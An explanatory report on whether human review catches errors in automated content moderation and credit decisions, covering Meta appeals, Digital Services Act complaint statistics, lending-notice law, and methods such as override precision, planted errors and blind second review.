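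The Board believed that the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Meta replied in February 2021 that this was not the cause. It said it could not exempt every picture containing those words, because some people add them to prohibited images to get them past the software. It also said that posts about breast cancer were rare compared with prohibited nudity, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. If Meta was right, restoring one picture and adding it to the training data would have made little difference.

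In July 2021, Meta improved the way Instagram's software uses text to recognise posts about breast cancer. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. This is good evidence that the appeal changed the system. The figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers kept up, or how many similar posts the software still removed by itself. In 2024, the Oversight Board was still referring to its 2021 recommendations in *Breast Self Exam*, a later case on the same subject.

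### Appeals that no person reads

Meta said that human reviewers handled most appeals, but it did not promise human review of every nudity appeal. It said software could also be useful for rechecking decisions, because the company typically launched automated removal only where the software was at least as accurate as human reviewers.

Average accuracy is the wrong test of whether a classifier can review appeals. A classifier may be right about 95 per cent of posts, but appeals come disproportionately from people whose posts are in the other 5 per cent. If the same classifier assesses one of those posts again, it will usually give the same score. A different model might help, provided it doesn't make the same errors.

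The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that in late 2023, during the war in Gaza, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence level its software needed to remove posts from Israel and Gaza. The software removed a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier's score and without review by anyone at Meta.

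People who want a post removed can have the same experience. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes how Meta handled a user's report of an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and it also closed the user's appeal automatically. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case. It had already banked a similar image of an American public figure because of media reports, but the Indian case had received no media coverage. A private person whose image circulates this way would rarely get any.

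An appeal is more likely to change a decision if it brings new information, such as a severance agreement in a lending case. Meta began letting people who appeal hate-speech removals choose a reason from a list after the Oversight Board recommended it. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million such appeals, and eight in ten of the people appealing chose a reason. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. The Board believes this can improve decisions but gives no figures on whether it did. Someone who posted genuine hatred can also choose "joke", so the answer is useful mainly because it prompts the reviewer to read the post differently.

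### The complaint rule in the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users complain about moderation decisions, including a decision to leave a reported post online. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not "solely on the basis of automated ...". Using only a classifier to decide an appeal, as in the Al-Shifa case, would probably violate this rule.

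Lawyers disagree about whether a person must therefore read every complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that staff can supervise the complaint-handling system instead. They cite Recital 58 in the Act's preamble, which calls for human review of "systems" rather than of each complaint. Article 20(6) fits their view less well because it restricts how platforms make "decisions", and software could still decide a particular complaint alone if staff supervised only the system.

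Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is that more complaints would overload moderators, who would then approve whatever the software had decided. They note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. But only a small share of removals lead to complaints, so moderators would have less to review than these figures suggest. TikTok received about 15.4 million complaints in the EU in the second half of 2025. A moderator who works 130 days in six months and reviews complaints for six hours a day can handle 46,800 at one minute each. TikTok would need about 330 such moderators, or about 1,650 if each complaint took five minutes. It had 3,738 moderators for the region in the first half of 2026. TikTok could therefore review every complaint quickly, but reviewing them carefully would occupy nearly half of its moderators for the region.

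Griffin and Stallman instead want a smaller number of well-trained, better-paid experts to review representative samples and correct the causes of errors. They would reserve thorough individual review for serious decisions, such as closing an account, and let those users communicate with a person. The Colombian cartoon case supports their emphasis on causes, since one correction to the image bank would have achieved more than 210 successful appeals did. But an audit does little for someone whose complaint isn't in the sample. If experts examined 10,000 of TikTok's complaints, each complaint would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being read.

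### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a more recent rate from very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed their decisions, wholly or in part, in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints. The rates differed greatly between companies.

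| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Act offers to a "self-graded error rate", but it can differ greatly from the actual error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 50,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. Users appeal one in five of the wrong removals, or 10,000, and 1 per cent of the correct ones, or 9,500. If the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 10,000 of 19,500 removals, or 51 per cent. That is about ten times the error rate, and the 40,000 wrongly removed posts that nobody appealed stay down.

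If the reviewers in this example defer too readily and correct only half of the mistakes they see, the rate falls to 26 per cent. A regulator who took a low rate as a sign of quality would then prefer the platform with the worse appeals process. YouTube's 9.6 per cent could mean that its original decisions are unusually accurate, that its reviewers seldom disagree with them, or that it receives many hopeless complaints. In the same six months, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users for making manifestly unfounded complaints. Online shops may have high rates because sellers supply missing documents after a removal and the shop then restores the product.

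TikTok's accuracy rate and reversal rate, for example, may have little to do with each other. The company says 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions were accurate, which implies about 2.5 million mistakes among the removals that Mobile Marketing Reads reports for the same six months. A reversal rate of 46.2 per cent on 15.4 million complaints implies about 7.1 million reversals. The two totals can't describe the same set of decisions, but they may not contradict each other, because complaints can also concern suspended accounts, restricted posts and rejected reports.

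Reversal rates can also mislead when a company classifies most appeals as invalid. *Report Appeals*, published by Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 161 appeals against decisions on reports. Automattic rejected two, approved none and classified the other 159 as invalid. Its reversal rate was zero, but it had decided only two appeals on their merits.

### Going to an outside body

A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, but very few do. Users submitted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. According to Maynard, 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision went against the platform.

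That figure probably reflects missing evidence more than mistaken moderation. If a platform doesn't supply the disputed post within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, without judging the post. Of its roughly 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, 72 per cent were defaults. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them. Counting defaults as losses for the platforms raises the share to 88 per cent, close to Maynard's figure for all such bodies. The Commission gives a lower rate of 52 per cent for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok closed in the first half of 2025.

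The Centre's results differ by rule and by type of mistake. On hate speech, it disagreed with 70 per cent of decisions to leave a reported post online but only 45 per cent of decisions to remove one. On restricted goods, such as drugs and weapons, it disagreed with 65 of 100 removals and none of 19 decisions to leave a post up. This suggests that platforms remove too little hate speech and too many posts about restricted goods, at least among the cases people bring to it.

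Those cases are not a random sample, because three civil-society organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes that the Centre reviewed and had reason to choose clear violations. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84 per cent of its reviewed cases, most of which were about hate speech in Slovak. This is useful evidence of weak moderation in a smaller language, but it doesn't show how much hate speech in Slovak the platforms miss overall.

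A decision from the Centre takes 65 days on average and does not bind the platform. Platforms sometimes implement these decisions anyway. TikTok, for example, followed the Centre's recommendation to restore a Romanian user's post, which had led to the suspension of his account, and to delete the penalty from his record. But the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions for the three organisations.

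### The account suspensions of 2025

Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, because the user may also lose photographs, contacts and income. During 2025, more than 500 people complained to the BBC that Meta had banned their Instagram or Facebook accounts and that they could not appeal or speak to anyone, according to MyJoyOnline. In one case the BBC reported that July, Instagram accused a man from near Aberdeen of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. His appeal failed, and Meta reinstated his accounts only after the BBC contacted its press office.

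People who write to a broadcaster are not representative, and some of the 500 may have broken the rules. Still, the complaints show that the ordinary appeals process did not reassure many users that anyone had considered their case. In the Aberdeen case, it also failed to reverse a decision that Meta withdrew as soon as someone with influence asked about it.

Outside review did little to help users with suspended accounts. After Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes over suspensions in June 2025, users sent it more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them within its remit. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the post, or sent only the user's profile bio.

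Across all platforms, the Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and disagreed with 35 per cent. We can't use that rate to estimate how many of the other suspensions were wrong, because the platforms determined which cases the Centre could examine. A default decision in the user's favour doesn't establish whether the suspension was wrong either. It includes no argument for restoring the account, and the user still doesn't know what she is supposed to have done.

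Meta's plan to rely more on AI also covers user support. Aswad, Carozza and two colleagues, all co-chairs of the Oversight Board, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could bring fewer wrongful removals and better explanations if the systems perform as promised. An AI assistant could explain a suspension sooner to a user whose messages would otherwise sit unanswered. But it helps someone wrongly accused by software only if it can get the case to a person with the power to reinstate her.

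### Regulators and complaint handling

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta and TikTok are failing to meet their transparency obligations* (Bellissens, 2025) describes the findings on researchers' access to data. The Commission also criticised Facebook's and Instagram's appeals because they did not appear to let users explain their side or submit supporting evidence. Preliminary findings are allegations that a company can answer. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

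In November 2025, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into whether users of X could appeal when the platform refused to remove a post they had reported, and whether its complaint system was easy to find and use.

National regulators also receive complaints from individuals. The Portugal Post (2026) describes an "explosion" in complaints to Portugal's regulator about how platforms handle complaints, from one in the first quarter of 2025 to 19 in the first quarter of 2026. Nineteen complaints are too few to establish a trend, and the rise may simply mean that more people have heard of the regulator.

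### What a refused borrower can ask for

A borrower who is refused a loan can ask for more than a suspended user can, but her rights depend on where she lives. In the EU, she can obtain a copy of the data that the bank and the credit bureau hold about her and have errors corrected. If a check of a credit database led to the refusal, the new Consumer Credit Directive requires the lender to tell her the result and which database it used. The directive also gives her the right to ask for human review.

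US law relies more on giving applicants reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. Neither law gives applicants a general right to have a person at the lender reconsider the application, although some lenders offer this.

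These rights work well when the mistake is in the data. If a bureau has recorded someone else's unpaid loan under an applicant's name, she will see it in her report and can have it removed. They work less well when every recorded fact is correct. The German man with the severance payment would have learned that his income was insufficient, but not that the system had no field for such a payment.

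American notices can be even vaguer. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. It must name factors it actually scored, but it can choose among several methods of identifying the most important ones.

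Suppose a bank requires 70 points and an applicant gets 60. Under the commentary, the bank can compare her either with people who only just passed or with all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Payment record | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 11 | 13 |

She falls furthest behind on income when compared with applicants who just passed, and on her payment record when compared with all applicants. Both answers are true, and her score is the same either way. A real scoring model uses many more factors, and the commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons, so the choice of method can determine which factors the lender tells her about.

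### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer-service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

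New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its report in March 2021. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. Many who complained had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same limit, but the bank assessed each spouse separately. Someone who has mainly used a card on her husband's account may have a much thinner credit history than he does.

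The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, which had damaged trust in its decisions. A woman who phoned to ask about her credit limit needed to be told that her own credit history was short. An employee who could only refer to the algorithm could not judge whether it had made a mistake, let alone correct one.

The investigation is strong evidence against the charge that the bank treated comparable men and women differently. It does not show that every credit limit was right, since a model can make the same mistake with both sexes. It also does not rule out a broader kind of unfairness. If women more often have short credit histories because their husbands opened the accounts, comparing people with equal histories leaves that difference out.

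### Refusals that leave no trace

Retraining a bank's model can also fail to correct wrongful refusals, because the bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants. Suppose 1,000 parents on leave apply to a bank that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 10 per cent. Its model estimates their risk at 12 per cent, but the true figure is 4 per cent. The bank refuses them all, including the 960 who would have repaid. When it next trains the model, it has no repayment records for such parents, so the new data can't correct the estimate.

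The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, corrects itself. If the model estimates the risk at 4 per cent and the true figure is 12, the bank lends to all 1,000 parents, about 120 default, and the next model is trained on those losses. A lender that trains only on the loans it made will therefore tend to find out where it has been too generous but not where it has been too strict.

Successful appeals produce some of the missing records, but not many. Suppose analysts approve ten of the refused parents on appeal, and all ten repay. Even if the model's estimate of 12 per cent were right, this would have a 28 per cent chance of happening. The analysts will also have chosen the safest cases, so the bank can't assume that the other 990 would have done as well. The bank could learn from a credit bureau whether any of those borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but their loans may have had different terms.

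The bank can still learn from the analysts' reasons without waiting for repayments. If they approved seven of the ten because the applicant's salary would resume within three months, the application form should ask when applicants will return to work.

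## Measuring whether review catches errors

A bank can learn from reviewers' reasons what its application form leaves out, but not whether the reviewers improve its decisions overall. To measure that, it has to count the errors they introduce as well as those they correct, using correct answers that don't come from the system or the reviewers it is testing.

### A worked example

Suppose a system makes recommendations in 10,000 cases and gets 800 wrong. Reviewers look at every case and override 300 recommendations. The organisation later establishes the right answer in each case and counts the results.

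| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Reviewer agrees | 680 | 9,020 | 9,700 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that reviewers correct, here 120 of 800, or 15 per cent. Override precision is the share of overrides that turn a wrong decision into a right one, here 120 of 300, or 40 per cent. Review increases the number of wrong decisions from 800 to 860, of which reviewers missed 680 and introduced 180.

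These reviewers' precision is five times what chance would produce, but still too low for them to overrule the system on their own. If they had picked 300 cases at random, only 24 of their overrides (8 per cent) would have corrected an error. The other 276 would have reversed a correct decision, leaving 1,052 errors. The organisation might do better if the reviewers referred the 300 cases they actually overrode to someone who could gather more information.

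According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for research on human oversight, effective oversight requires that errors are detectable, that the overseer can identify them, and that the available interventions work. A low catch rate can result when any of these conditions isn't met. A reviewer can't detect a severance payment that appears nowhere in the file, a rushed moderator may miss a plainly visible detail, and an adviser may spot a mistake but lack the authority to correct it. More training would help only the moderator, and only if she had time to use it.

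### When an override pays

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let G be the gain from a good override, L the loss from a bad one, and p the override precision. An average override is then worth pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, review is worthwhile only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, 40 per cent are right, so review would be worthwhile only if correcting an error gained more than 1.5 times what introducing one lost. The net gain would also have to cover the reviewers' pay.

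In lending, the threshold depends on whether the officer overrides a rejection or an approval. Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank 500 euros and a default costs it 4,500. When an officer approves applicants the system rejected, her precision, meaning the share who repay, must exceed 4,500/5,000, or 90 per cent, for the bank to profit. If she approves 100 such borrowers and 85 repay, the bank earns 42,500 euros from them and loses 67,500 on the rest.

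The threshold for refusing someone the system approved is only a 10 per cent chance of default. Suppose the officer refuses 100 such applicants, of whom 20 would have defaulted. The bank avoids losses of 90,000 euros and gives up earnings of 40,000, so it gains 50,000 euros even though she wrongly refused 80 people. The formula includes only the losses that someone chooses to count. If the bank valued the harm to each wrongly refused applicant at 1,000 euros, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent and these refusals would no longer be worthwhile.

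The same applies to posts. In the earlier routing example, removing a harmless post counted as a loss of 20 units and leaving a harmful one up as a loss of 5. A moderator who restores posts that the software removed needs a precision above 20 per cent, while one who removes posts that it left up needs a precision above 80 per cent. An organisation should calculate precision separately for each kind of override, because a single figure would hide this difference.

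### What an agreement rate can show

Reviewers in the worked example agreed with the system in 97 per cent of cases. The agreement rate is popular because managers can calculate it without knowing the right answers, but this also limits what it can show. A team with the same agreement rate would leave 1,052 errors if it chose its 300 overrides at random, and 500 if all its overrides were correct.

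The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The Supervisor notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged. Neither explanation can be ruled out without the system's error rate.

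The agreement rate is more useful once the system's error rate is known. If a system makes 800 errors in 10,000 cases and reviewers override only 300 of its recommendations, they must have missed at least 500 errors, so their catch rate can't exceed 37.5 per cent. Reviewers who overrode every error and nothing else would have agreed with the system in 92 per cent of cases, whereas these reviewers agreed in 97 per cent. The missed errors don't prove that reviewers deferred to the system, because they may have studied every file but lacked the decisive fact.

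*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI that writes and tests software, proposes a stricter rule that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This holds only over enough cases. If a system errs once in 100 cases, an analyst who has reviewed 20 has about an 82 per cent chance of having seen no errors.

### Predicting bank managers' ratings

Another approach is to test whether software can predict reviewers' decisions. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tried this in *Managers Versus Machines*, using 37,449 risk ratings that a large American bank gave 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer from 1 (safe) to 15 (risky). A manager then looked at the rating, the firm's finances and qualitative evidence, such as how well its owners had handled a downturn, and set the final rating that the bank used in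 lending decisions.

The best model, a random forest, predicted the managers' final rating exactly in 95.9 per cent of cases. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. Harding and Vasconcelos call their models relatively simple, but a simpler model, a penalised logistic regression, predicted the rating exactly in only 53.7 per cent of cases.

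The managers left the scorecard's rating unchanged in only 20,526 cases, or 55 per cent, so they were not rubber-stamping it. Most of their changes were towards higher risk. But a reviewer who often disagrees with a system can still be predictable, for example if she always adds a point for firms that depend on one large customer.

Nor does the result show that the managers were right. Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately set defaults aside, partly because the data contained only 359. A model trained to copy managers will also copy their mistakes. The researchers suggest that the bank could process loans faster and more cheaply without managers for this task, with very comparable results. That follows only if the bank is content with the ratings it already has, and if somebody still supplies the assessments of a firm's owners. (Dropping the qualitative and categorical facts cost the model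 just 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so it may not need many of them.)

The 95.9 per cent may also be too high for new customers. The bank rated each firm more than eight times on average. If ratings of the same firm appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could have reached that figure partly by memorising firms instead of reproducing the manager's reasoning.

The researchers found 14 managers out of 328 whose ratings the model predicted significantly less well, and inferred that a few people caused most of the deviations. At the 5 per cent significance level they used, chance alone would produce about 16 such managers. It would be more informative to check whether a manager's deviations predict defaults, which would mean she has information the model lacks. Liu applied this kind of check to Chinese loan officers and found that their deviations from their own predicted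 decisions predicted how loans turned out.

### Testing the reviewers directly

An organisation can learn more by changing what reviewers see, or by giving them cases with known answers.

Reviewers can record a decision before they see the recommendation, then revise it if they wish. The Supervisor notes that some radiologists already work this way. The record distinguishes two problems that look the same in the final decision. If an analyst first approves the man with the severance payment, then refuses him after seeing a red light, she has given up a correct judgement. If she refuses him from the start, she has missed or misunderstood the payment.

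Reviewers are sometimes right to change their answers, so the organisation should compare how often they switch from right to wrong with how often they switch from wrong to right. Recording a first answer takes little of the time available to an analyst with two cases a day, but a lot of the time available to a moderator with 40 seconds per post. Reviewers may also enter a careless first answer if they know they can change it. And a moderator who receives only flagged posts already knows that the software flagged them, so the platform would have to mix in some unflagged ones.

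Reviewers can be tested by planting known errors among the cases they review. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A bank could create an application in which the file contains a severance agreement but the system recommends refusal for lack of income. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the catch rate on planted errors over time and periodically testing whether reviewers can still do the task without the machine.

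A test that uses planted errors also needs planted correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a team catches 12 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent; if it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent. The organisation running the test has to write realistic cases and make sure that no letters are sent to fictitious applicants. The test covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and reviewers may be more alert than usual if one case in ten contains a planted error when real errors occur in one in a hundred.

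In a **blind second review**, a second person judges a random sample of finished cases without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The Supervisor distinguishes this from asking a colleague to confirm a decision she can already see, because she may defer to the first reviewer.

A plain random sample is inefficient because it includes few overrides. In the worked example, 500 random cases would include only about 15. A better approach would be to re-examine 200 of the 300 overrides and 500 of the 9,700 agreements, then scale each result up to its group. The 500 agreements would contain about 35 errors, which would put the total number of missed errors between 460 and 900. Re-examining all 700 cases would take 350 hours at half an hour per loan file, or about 58 hours at five minutes per post.

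The second reviewers make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5 per cent of the 9,020 cases in which the system and the first reviewer were both right, extrapolating from the sample would count about 450 correct decisions as errors, on top of the 680 real ones. A third person should therefore settle the disagreements. Even then, people in the sample get a correction only after the wrong decision has taken effect.

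The clearest test of deference is to hide the system's recommendation from reviewers in a random half of cases. If the organisation in the example did this, each half would contain about 400 cases that the system got wrong. Reviewers who see the recommendation get 60 of these right. If those who don't see it get 180 right, seeing the recommendation is causing reviewers to get cases wrong that they would otherwise get right. If they also get about 60 right, reviewers lack the necessary information or skill.

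The test can lead to more wrong decisions. If unaided reviewers misjudge a fifth of the 4,600 cases that the system would have got right, they will make 920 errors on those cases, compared with 90 by their aided colleagues. Using closed cases avoids this harm, although reviewers may take less care when their answers have no effect. The Joint Research Centre's experiment included a group without advice to allow this kind of comparison, while the slider experiment varied how far lenders could depart from the recommendation.

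These tests measure whether reviewers judge cases correctly, but not whether they can change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to mean much the same thing as formal oversight, and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes. A platform could track 50 overrides to see whether each one held. If a moderator correctly restores a cartoon and a matching bank removes it again the next day, her override had no lasting effect.

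### The loans nobody made

A bank that judges lending decisions by whether loans are repaid has that information only for the loans it grants, which is known as the selective labels problem. It can measure how often reviewers were right to approve applicants the system rejected, but not how often they were right to refuse applicants the system approved. It also can't calculate a full catch rate, the share of all the system's errors that reviewers correct.

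*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports rare data on how often borrowers default when a lender would normally have rejected them. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, so the sample included some of these borrowers. In the sample, 66 per cent of borrowers fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39 per cent of those accepted in the usual way.

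These figures appear inconsistent. Accepted loans outnumber rejections in the data by more than two to one, so even if every rejected applicant had failed to pay, the overall rate would have been only 58 per cent. The data probably leave out many rejections, because Monedo had historically accepted only 20 to 40 per cent of applicants. At an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, about 78 per cent of rejected applicants would have fallen behind, so the system would have been right about most of them but wrong about the 22 per cent who would have paid.

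Testing a model only on accepted loans makes it look better than it is. In one simulation, such a test predicted that 1.4 per cent of newly approved borrowers would default, when about 21 per cent did. A bank that relied on the test would underestimate how many errors its officers had to catch.

Approving a random sample of rejected applicants solves this, but it costs money. Suppose the bank that earns 500 euros on a repaid loan and loses 4,500 on a default approves 500 rejected applicants at random, and 80 per cent repay. It loses 250,000 euros and learns that the true repayment rate is probably between 76 and 84 per cent, too low to justify approving everyone like them. A hundred people also end up with debts they can't pay. Smaller loans would reduce the bank's losses and the borrowers' debts, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. The bank could exclude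 the riskiest applicants, but it would then learn nothing about whether they would repay.

Kozodoi and colleagues also offer a cheaper, statistical way to evaluate a model. The bank uses an existing score to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of default, repeatedly draws hypothetical outcomes from those estimates, and measures the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating how well a model ranked borrowers from 0.123 to 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method became less accurate in simulations where people overrode the model for reasons missing from the data, which gives lenders another reason to make officers record what they know.

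### Posts without an agreed right answer

A lender can check a decision against later repayments, but a platform has no such outcome to check, and the people it might ask for the right answer disagree. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared judgements of the same ten real comments from the news site AOL by the AI system of OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections, by OpenWeb's professional moderators, and by 863 registered users. There were two comments in each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information.

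The AI's decisions differed from the professionals' on four of the ten comments, including both hate-speech comments. The AI's output favoured publishing seven comments, and the professionals published five. About two thirds of users' individual decisions were to publish. Overall, users' decisions matched the AI's 64.67 per cent of the time and the professionals' 54.31 per cent of the time.

Much of the AI's lead in matching users arises because it was about as lenient as they were, so the lead doesn't show that it understood them better. A rule that published every comment would have matched users 66 per cent of the time. Barnoy warns against treating closeness to users as accuracy, and against treating the professionals as a gold standard, since they apply an employer's policy and manage its legal and reputational risks.

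The result of a test can reverse depending on whose decisions count as correct. The professionals overrode the AI in four cases. Their override precision, the share of overrides that were correct, is 100 per cent if their own decisions are the standard and 25 per cent if the majority view of users is. Under the user standard, the one correct override had the support of 50.3 per cent of users.

Ten comments are far too few to establish error rates. Users saw them without the surrounding conversation, the survey was OpenWeb's own, and an AI decision to hold a comment meant only that a person had to approve it. The study is better evidence that the three groups set different thresholds than of how much those thresholds usually differ. Users' reasons support the finding that thresholds differ, since in 35 per cent of their decisions to publish, they said the comment was toxic but not bad enough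 to remove.

A platform can ask its test panel what a post expresses and whether the rules require its removal. If panel members agree on what it expresses but disagree on whether it must be removed, the rule is unclear, and marking a moderator down for choosing one side is a poor measure of accuracy. Catch rates are most meaningful for posts on which several trained people, working separately, reach the same answer. The platform should report how many posts don't meet that condition instead of excluding them without saying so.

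### An audit of moderation software

OpenWeb's system draws partly on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective and four other commercial services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The audit tested the services on text that people had already labelled. The table shows results for two of the four datasets, one of openly hateful comments and one of posts that often express hate through stereotypes and hints.

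| Service | Open: harmless text flagged | Open: hateful text missed | Implied: harmless text flagged | Implied: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

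All five services missed more hate speech when it was implied. They also tended to flag reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate speech, and harmless text that mentioned Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQIA+ people. In a third dataset, partly written by AI, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

The companies may have changed their services since 2024, and a platform can choose its own cut-offs. For the openly hateful comments, the researchers kept only texts that every annotator had labelled the same way, so the services probably do worse on the disputed posts that reach moderators.

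Half of the test material was hateful, a far higher share than on a real platform. If 100 of 10,000 posts were hateful, Amazon's error rates on open hate would produce about 92 correct flags and 743 wrong ones. A perfect moderator would override 89 per cent of these flags. Moderators who agreed with 97 per cent of them would be removing hundreds of harmless posts.

The audit tested software without reviewers, so it can't show how many of these errors moderators would catch. It does suggest which errors to plant when testing moderators, such as labeling a reclaimed slur "hateful" or a polite sentence built on a racist stereotype "harmless."

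### Warning signs and how to check them

| Warning sign | What it may mean | Test that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override | The system is accurate, or reviewers defer or lack authority | Estimate the system's error rate by blind review, then plant errors |
| Reviewers override often, but errors don't fall | They lack information, or distrust the system in general | Check override precision separately for each direction |
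| Decisions take only seconds | The cases are easy, or nobody reads them | Plant errors in the fastest queues |
| Reviewers often drop their first judgement | They are learning from the system, or deferring to it | Compare switches towards right and wrong recommendations |
| A model predicts nearly every decision | Reviewers are consistent, or add nothing to the data | See whether their departures from the model predict outcomes |
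| One group receives most of the unfavourable overrides | Reviewers know something relevant, or are prejudiced | Repeat the review with group details hidden, and follow up outcomes |
| Few approved borrowers default | The bank chooses well, or refuses too many people | Approve a small random sample of refusals |
| Moderators disagree about the same posts | The rule is vague, context is missing, or someone was careless | Give a panel the posts with and without context |
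| Appeals reverse fewer decisions | First decisions have improved, or appeal reviewers defer | Blind-review a random sample that includes decisions nobody appealed |
| Overrides appear in the log, but complaints continue | Another system undoes them, or they were wrong | Trace a sample of overrides to the final outcome |
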